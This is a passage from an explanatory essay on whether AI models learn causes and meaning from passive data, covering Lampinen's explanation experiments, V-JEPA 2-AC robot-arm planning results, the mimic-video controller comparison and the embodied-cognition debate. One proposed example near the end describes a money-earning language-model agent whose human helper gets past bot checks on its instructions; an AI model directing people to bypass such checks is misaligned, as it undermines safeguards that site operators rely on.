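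Explanations were important in harder tasks. In one, an object earned a reward if it was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, but during training the rewarded object was always unique in all three. As with the cat and the train, the data couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

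Lampinen and colleagues then gave a related task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could apply the method when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

This is good evidence against the claim that a passively trained model can only repeat causal facts it has read. It is weaker evidence for learning from raw video, because the imitating network received an exact record of the expert's actions, and the expert experimented systematically. The worlds were also tiny and allowed few experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expected models that also learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies. Many chat assistants now receive such training, so the assistants'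 success is weaker evidence of what passive learning can do. *The Causal Description Gap* reports that later tests of causal reasoning in language models have given uneven results.

### Giving V-JEPA 2 a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 shows how much action data a video model may need before it can control something. After pretraining, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on top, with about 300 million parameters, using under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. For each frame, seven numbers recorded the gripper's position, orientation and how far it was open. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The data included failed attempts, but no labels identified the failures or the task.

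The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from the current frame, the arm's state and an action. To use it, somebody supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as the cup in its new place. The system then searches for the actions $a$ whose predicted result is closest to that photograph:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert P(a;\, s, E(x)) - E(x_{\text{goal}}) \rVert_1$$

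Here $x$ is the current camera image, $s$ the arm's state, $E$ the encoder and $P$ the new predictor. The search tries many random actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats. The arm then makes the first movement of the best plan, takes another picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed any training data, and compared it with Octo, a controller that learns by imitating demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, out of ten per task in each laboratory.

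| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

Octo had trained on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2, including over a million recorded attempts from other collections, so a shortage of robot data doesn't explain its lower scores. But Octo imitates while V-JEPA 2 plans, so we can't tell from the comparison how much V-JEPA 2's million hours of video contributed.

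V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. Chance may explain part of this. The longer task also came with extra photographs of intermediate stages, such as the box in the gripper, so people had already divided the problem into steps. Without such help, long tasks are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

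The system was also sensitive to camera position. It had to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" would move the arm, often without the robot's base in view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one. In an example where the correct movement was 10 centimetres, the movement the system rated best was in the right direction but only about half as far.

The researchers also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, using the same robot data. In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many candidates. These results support LeCun's practical case for latent prediction, though V-JEPA 2-AC's larger search may explain some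 of the difference in success.

V-JEPA 2-AC therefore needed records of actions, but it didn't need to choose those actions itself. Lampinen's network likewise learned from somebody else's interventions and acted only when tested.

### Controllers built on pictures or on video

Many robot controllers, such as the one Levine's company builds on Gemma, start from a model trained on images and text. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues argue that video is a better starting point because still pictures don't show how objects move. They compared PaliGemma, an image–text model with 3 billion parameters, with Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with 2 billion. They gave both the same robot data and the same network design for turning internal states into movements. The table shows success rates in percent.

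| Test | Built on image–text model | Built on video model |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER-Bridge, simulated | 35.4 | 46.9 |
| LIBERO, simulated | 85.9 | 93.9 |
| Real robot, packing | 22.2 | 72.2 |
| Real robot, handing over a package | 60.7 | 92.6 |

On LIBERO, the controller built on video matched the other controller's best result using a tenth of the action data. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time.

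In another test, Pai and colleagues gave the movement network the video model's representation of what happened next, taken from an expert's recording, instead of a prediction. The network then succeeded almost every time, so most failures apparently came from the prediction rather than from turning it into movements. The prediction didn't have to be a finished video. The best average results in the SIMPLER simulations came from a single pass through the video model, without removing the noise from the predicted frames. This fits LeCun's view that a controller doesn't need every visible detail.

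The comparison has some weaknesses. Each training step for the video-based controller took about 69 times as much computation. It was also worse at stacking blocks, at 12.5% to 20.8%, until the researchers tuned a setting separately for each task. The lead researchers did much of the work as interns at mimic robotics, a company with an interest in the method. The image–text controller copied the design of one of Physical Intelligence's systems but lacked that system's extensive training on other robots, so the result doesn't show that the video-based controller beats the original system.

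It also doesn't compare video with text, because Cosmos-Predict2 takes written instructions and learned from captioned video. It does support the claim that, for the same amount of robot data, captioned video can prepare a model for physical tasks better than captioned pictures do.

### Whether meaning needs a body

Some researchers think that acting does more than help a learner find causes. According to embodied cognition, intelligence depends on interacting with the real world, and symbols have no meaning without that interaction. Some versions of this view tie thought to staying alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, for example, argued that rationality depends on the processes by which a body regulates itself. On such a view, understanding the word "cup" might include knowing how to grip one and having a reason to care whether the tea is hot.

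A robot meets some of these demands. When V-JEPA 2-AC misjudges where the rim of a cup is, the gripper closes on air, so the model's success depends on the actual cup. But the miss doesn't harm the model, or change it, since its training is over. Cojocariu, who thinks grounding requires something to be at stake, would probably not consider this enough.

Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence requires grounding and interaction but not a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting what comes next, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think language models already predict without grounding, but that the other three require it because symbols alone give a system no way to rank outcomes or learn from its actions. On their definition, a digital environment is enough. They treat survival as one very hard goal among others, so an equally demanding goal in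 a rich enough digital world could also produce intelligence.

One proposed example is a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a set sum by a deadline. It might sell software, compare what each product earns and put more effort into the one that earns the most. A person helps by transferring money and getting past bot checks, but only follows instructions.

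This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence needs a body, but it does less to explain what the agent's words mean. Selling software gives the agent direct experience of files, prices and customers' replies, but not of cups, so the meaning of its word "cup" would still depend on what people had written. Ma and Narayanan think a system could in principle learn physical intuition from images and sound. They accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire it, but argue that an agent in a digital world doesn't need it.

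They also claim that a system can't understand causes without interacting. Lampinen's experiments support part of this, because the network had to intervene to discover the new link. But it had learned how to do this from records alone, so a system needn't interact during training.

Human cases also count against the strongest versions of the embodied view. Someone born without arms can understand what it is to grasp a cup with a hand, although she has never done it. But she can act on the world in other ways, so her case shows only that understanding an action doesn't require having performed it.
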